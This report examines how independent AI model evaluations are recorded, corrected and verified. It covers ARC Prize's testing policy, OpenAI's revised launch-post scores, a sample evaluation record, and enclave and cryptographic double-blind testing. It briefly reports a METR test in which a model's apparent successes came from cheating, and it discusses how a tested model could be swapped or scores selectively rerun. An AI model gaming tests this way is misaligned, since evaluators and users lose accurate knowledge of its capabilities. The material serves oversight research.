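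Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from controlling it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Other organisations have stricter rules. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. ARC Prize requires staff and board members to disclose previous or pending employment with a developer whose models it tests, and to stay out of decisions about that developer. An evaluation record should at least include the same information about everyone who ran or marked the evaluation.

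### ARC Prize's policy in practice

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* shows how a small evaluator can apply many of these ideas. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and a configuration file for each model that lists the name, reasoning levels and token limits. Tools are off unless the file enables them. For the public tasks of its two older benchmarks, ARC Prize also publishes the model's outputs, the score on each task, the time and the cost. For ARC-AGI-3, it publishes replays of each move in a game. If ARC Prize leaves out a reasoning level, it explains why.

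Outsiders can therefore rerun the public tasks and rescore many of the saved outputs, but they have to trust ARC Prize on the semi-private tasks behind the main scores. Three academics review the policy and the general approach, but they don't check every result. Several AI developers donate to ARC Prize, which lists its donors and says they have no influence over testing or publication.

Each score ARC Prize publishes comes from a single run. This keeps costs down and rules out picking the best of several identical runs, but readers can't see how much the score would vary if the test were repeated.

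The policy also has a numerical test for open-source systems that outsiders submit for verification. ARC Prize runs these on its semi-private tasks and accepts the new score if it is close enough to the public one:

| Benchmark | Maximum difference between the two scores |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points |

These limits don't apply to the commercial models that ARC Prize itself tests. The limits can catch a system that does well only because its builders tuned it to the public tasks. But a 15-point limit does little when scores are low, because a system that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass.

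The 3-point limit has the opposite problem, because it can reject honest submissions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each set. If we treat these as random samples and a system's true average is 50% on both, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points. Chance alone would put the system outside the limit almost two times in three, and more than two times in five if its true average were 90%. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets closely, which may reduce the variation somewhat. A limit based on the number of tasks and the score would reject fewer honest submissions.

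ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, but the 12 Astra runs in its published ARC-AGI-3 results cost between $17,332 and $49,791. In June 2026, ARC Prize also noted on its leaderboard that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

ARC Prize hasn't explained the difference, either in its policy or in its article on Astra. One possible explanation is that it calculates costs from retail prices but accepts free credits from developers, so it may have paid much less itself, though the policy makes no exception for this. The limit may also date from the older benchmarks, where a model answers a puzzle without playing through a long game. The policy links to the Astra tests, so ARC Prize has edited it since then, but it kept the limit. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, none of the Astra scores would exist. A sentence beside the results explaining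 the exception and who paid would have been enough.

### OpenAI's changing launch post

A record also has to show what changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then withdrew it. When it reappeared later that afternoon, results for five metrics had changed:

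| Metric and model | 2:23 p.m. | After 5 p.m. | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported |
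| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. TNW thought the edits mostly favoured Astra. Edits to three metrics made Astra look better, while edits to the other two improved the scores of Sol or of Anthropic's models.

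OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its "best estimate of available model performance". It said it had withdrawn the post for a reason that it couldn't disclose but that was unrelated to the scores. Before that, the company had blamed a software bug and then an internet outage.

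Random variation may explain some of the changes. All the FrontierMath percentages, including Astra's constant 97.6%, fit a test with 41 problems. If the test had 41 problems, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34, and two runs could easily differ that much. But OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from public leaderboards, so it may have used a different source.

The hallucination rates are harder to explain this way. Both returned to exactly their original values, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had run the test again, so it probably restored the old results. OpenAI explained the change to Sol's ExploitBench score by saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

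Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The archived copies don't prove that OpenAI picked favourable runs, and the company later undid the most flattering change. But without the number of questions or a list of runs, nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out. In its own guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to describe their tests in more detail than this.

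Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits, because checkpoints, settings and graders often change in the days before a launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

This could be a short correction log under the results, with each entry giving the time, the old and new scores, and the reason for the change. An entry for ExploitBench might have read: "GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.5% to 11.5%, now at a reasoning level that is not on sale." Whoever wrote that would probably have noticed that the new score wasn't an estimate of the performance available to customers.

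A log should also distinguish errors from changes of method. If the marking program had a bug, the corrected score should replace the old one. If the developer used a different reasoning level, both scores may be valid, and the new one needs its own line. OpenAI cites a good example of openness about changed results from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when reviewers stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Readers can see both figures and the reason for the difference.

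### A completed record

The record below is for the evaluator in the opening example, which originally published a score of 61%:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its public safeguards on, the model solves 62% of the tasks in one attempt |
| Purpose | Comparison with other models in the same scaffold, not a measure of the most this model can do |
| Tester | The evaluator; no payment from the developer. One of four staff left the developer 14 months earlier and took no part in the marking |
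| Model | Dated identifier from the developer's API, used 5–7 October 2026. The developer supplied no hash of the weights |
| Safeguards | On. An older model answered nine tasks, including task 41 |
| Tasks | All 100 in edition 2; six differ from edition 1 |
| Scaffold | Standard scaffold, version 3.2, with a command line and no debugger. The digest of the computing environment is in the data file |
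| Settings | Medium effort, default temperature, 400,000 tokens and 40 minutes per task, one attempt |
| Scoring | Marking program 2.1. A repair fails if it disables any feature of the program |
| Result | 62 of 100, standard error 4.9 points. With the nine fallback tasks as failures: 60 of 100. On the model's own answers: 60 of 91, or 66% |
| Failures | 24 wrong repairs, 9 that ran out of time, 5 that disabled a feature. The host also rejected four requests, which the evaluator reran |
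| Cost | 31 million tokens, $412 at retail prices |
| Available records | Public: results for all tasks, scaffold code. On request: transcripts. Withheld: seven inputs that crash real software. The API returned no reasoning text |
| Developer's reply | One attempt at medium effort understates what the model can do |
| Corrections | 9 November 2026, version 1.1: score changed from 61% to 62%. The marking program had stopped too early on task 98 and rejected a correct repair. The evaluator rescored all saved outputs, and no other result changed. Version 1.0 remains online |

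Task 98 is one of the six tasks that differ from edition 1, so the correction doesn't affect the earlier comparison on the 94 shared tasks. The evaluator had kept the outputs, so it could make the correction within a day and without any new runs. The entry for the model is the least certain because it relies on what the developer said.

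## Testing when neither side can reveal its material

The evaluator in the opening example had to trust the developer about which weights had run. When the questions are private, the developer similarly can't check that they were sound or that every model got the same ones. Either side could remove the other's doubt by handing over its material, but weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and questions lose their value once they enter training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other has good reason to withhold.

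Testing through the developer's API protects the weights but shows the developer the questions. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimating that researchers had sent 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that allowed training on them. A promise not to keep the data helps, and ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 at launch without one, but an evaluator can't verify that the developer keeps that promise. Developers hardly ever give evaluators the weights instead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

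### Hashes and trusted third parties

The easiest partial solution is for each side to publish a hash before the test. The evaluator hashes its question file, and the developer hashes the score it expects. When they reveal the originals, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that neither side changed its file after seeing the result. The developer should add a long random string to its prediction before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could work out the prediction by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100 and checking which one matches.

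An evaluator that wants to keep most of its tasks secret can publish a separate hash for each, again with a random string added. If the two sides argue about task 41, the evaluator can reveal only that task. But a hash alone can't show that the developer ran the matching file.

Both sides can give their material to a neutral organisation, which runs the test, checks what actually runs and reports the result. This needs no new technology, and the test runs at normal speed. However, developers would have to give up some control, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and both sides would have to agree on an organisation they trust. That organisation would hold the weights and the questions in readable form, so a single break-in could expose both.

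### How a sealed environment works

Confidential computing uses hardware to do much of the third party's job. An enclave is a sealed environment in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that two organisations can follow:

1. The two sides agree on the test and on who will receive the results. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock version of its model or questions to practise on.
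2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers.
3. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The processor signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed list is the attestation report.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old one.
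5. Each side sends its code and private material through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides have approved the code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The temporary key that encrypted its memory disappears.

The hashes in step 4 are useful only if someone knows which software they belong to. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with an identical hash. If an operator has secretly changed one line, the hashes won't match.

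Step 5 is harder because the code may contain trade secrets. A developer may want to hide how its model runs, and an evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

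The report in step 3 covers the software but not the weights, which arrive later. To prove which checkpoint ran, the approved code must also hash the weights and include the hash in the signed results.

### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners. AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested the model. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, supplied AVERI's questions, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handled the submissions and approvals.

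The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family Google had released the year before. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

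| | Google | AVERI and Singapore's institute | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts and answers | No | Yes, each for its own test | No |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | Only in part | No |
| AVERI's findings | In a confidential report | AVERI only | No |

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own pilot report, Google then received a mostly qualitative account with some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind. The pilot tested the procedure, but since nobody published a score, it can't show whether outside results agree with Google's own.

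Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements rather than the pilot. They give no total cost or running time, but they say that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware. An earlier trial, in 2024, supports this. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute rehearsed the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test.

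### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

Users of an enclave normally rely on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, because each build uses private signing keys. The partners also found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and say AVERI accepted the setup.

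Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that the setup made prompts much less likely to end up in server logs and later in training data. Such accidental leaks are probably the more common danger, but AVERI still had to trust that Google hadn't deliberately built a way to extract the prompts. An independent cloud provider and an independent verification service would have reduced the need for trust, though the uninspected code would have remained.

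AVERI apparently also relied on Google to identify the weights. The pilot protected the questions better than it verified which checkpoint was tested, since Trask and colleagues don't mention a published hash that would let anyone compare the tested file with another copy.

Testing larger models will be harder. The pilot ran on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2,000 GB for its weights alone, or 25 such processors. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves through similar side channels and by causing faults in the hardware.

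Some tests can't run on a sealed machine. The web server in task 41 could run inside the enclave, but a test of web browsing has to send requests outside it. Tests that examine a model's internal activity need another layer of software to release selected signals without revealing the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a design for this layer and describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the layer itself.

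### Cryptography without trusted hardware

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides calculate a result together without either of them, or a chip manufacturer, seeing everything. Suppose the developer holds the number 12, the evaluator holds 30, and they want the sum. The developer splits 12 at random into 47 and −35 and sends the −35. The evaluator splits 30 into 38 and −8 and sends the −8. The developer adds 47 and −8 to get 39, and the evaluator adds 38 and −35 to get 3. These results add up to 42, and the −35 and −8 they exchanged don't on their own reveal the original numbers.

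Multiplication takes more messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token. Rajore and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on a test of 5,153 samples:

| Method | Time per sample | Whole test at that rate | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
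| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the time, while multi-party computation took more than 200 times as long and sent about 39 GB per sample. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is fair for a small model and an important test. For a model hundreds of times larger that works on each task for hours, the overhead would be impractical. Multi-party computation also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret, and its fastest versions assume that both sides follow the protocol.

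In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced that answer to that question, which the evaluator can check without seeing the weights. The proof also has to fix the random numbers used in sampling, or the developer could generate fifty answers and prove only the best one.

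Producing a zero-knowledge proof of which model answered takes far more computation than running the model. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two proposals for audits that use these proofs, and both assume that the developer can see the whole audit, including the questions. For now, they suit an evaluator that doubts which model answered but doesn't mind revealing its questions. An evaluator that wants to test a large model with secret questions has no practical cryptographic alternative to the enclave.

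### Which disputes attestation would settle

Attestation can prove that a test ran as described, so it would settle a dispute only if the two sides disagree about what ran.

| Cause of conflict | What an attested run can prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which file ran, if the code hashed the weights | Whether customers get the same file |
| Safeguards | Which classifiers and fallback models were present | Whether the public service uses the same ones |
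| Host | That the agreed software ran | Whether that software has a fault |
| Scaffold | Which version ran | Whether it suits the model |
| Settings and budget | The exact values | Whether they fit the claim |
| Tasks and scoring | That both tests used the same files | Whether the questions and marking are sound |
| Chance | Nothing | How much the score varies between runs |

Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case in which attestation would have helped. If the arena had tested an attested model, comparing its hash with that of the weights Meta released would have revealed the mismatch on the first day. A signed record of OpenAI's run of o3 on FrontierMath could have supplied most of the details that are still unknown, including the token limit and the number of attempts.

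Attestation would not have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI objected to the design of ARC Prize's scaffold and didn't dispute that ARC Prize had run it. Likewise, if the software that lost gpt-oss's effort setting on the way to Amazon's servers had run in an enclave, the attestation report would have correctly identified the software without flagging the fault.

In the opening example, the developer and the evaluator both reported their tests honestly, so attesting both runs would leave the gap at 17 points. With attestation, they could skip some of the checks on each other's records, but they would still need to rescore the outputs and swap scaffolds.

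An enclave could allow those comparisons where secrecy now prevents them. The developer could load its private scaffold and the evaluator its private tasks, and the enclave would release only the four scores of a swap test. For rescoring, the enclave could run both marking programs on both sets of outputs.

It is harder to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine's pollution controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls which model runs. To rule out a swap, the developer would have to attest its public service too, so that customers could compare the hash with the one from the evaluation. Comparing both versions' answers to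 the same prompts is easier but less reliable.

Keeping test questions secret can also hide errors in them. A developer that can see neither the questions nor the answers is unlikely to find errors like those in FrontierMath's first version, or to show that a grader was wrong. It also can't help as much with elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said after an early audit that they could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. With mock questions, the developer can give some of that help. To find errors, the two sides can appoint an auditor, independent of both, to read the private questions and marking rules.
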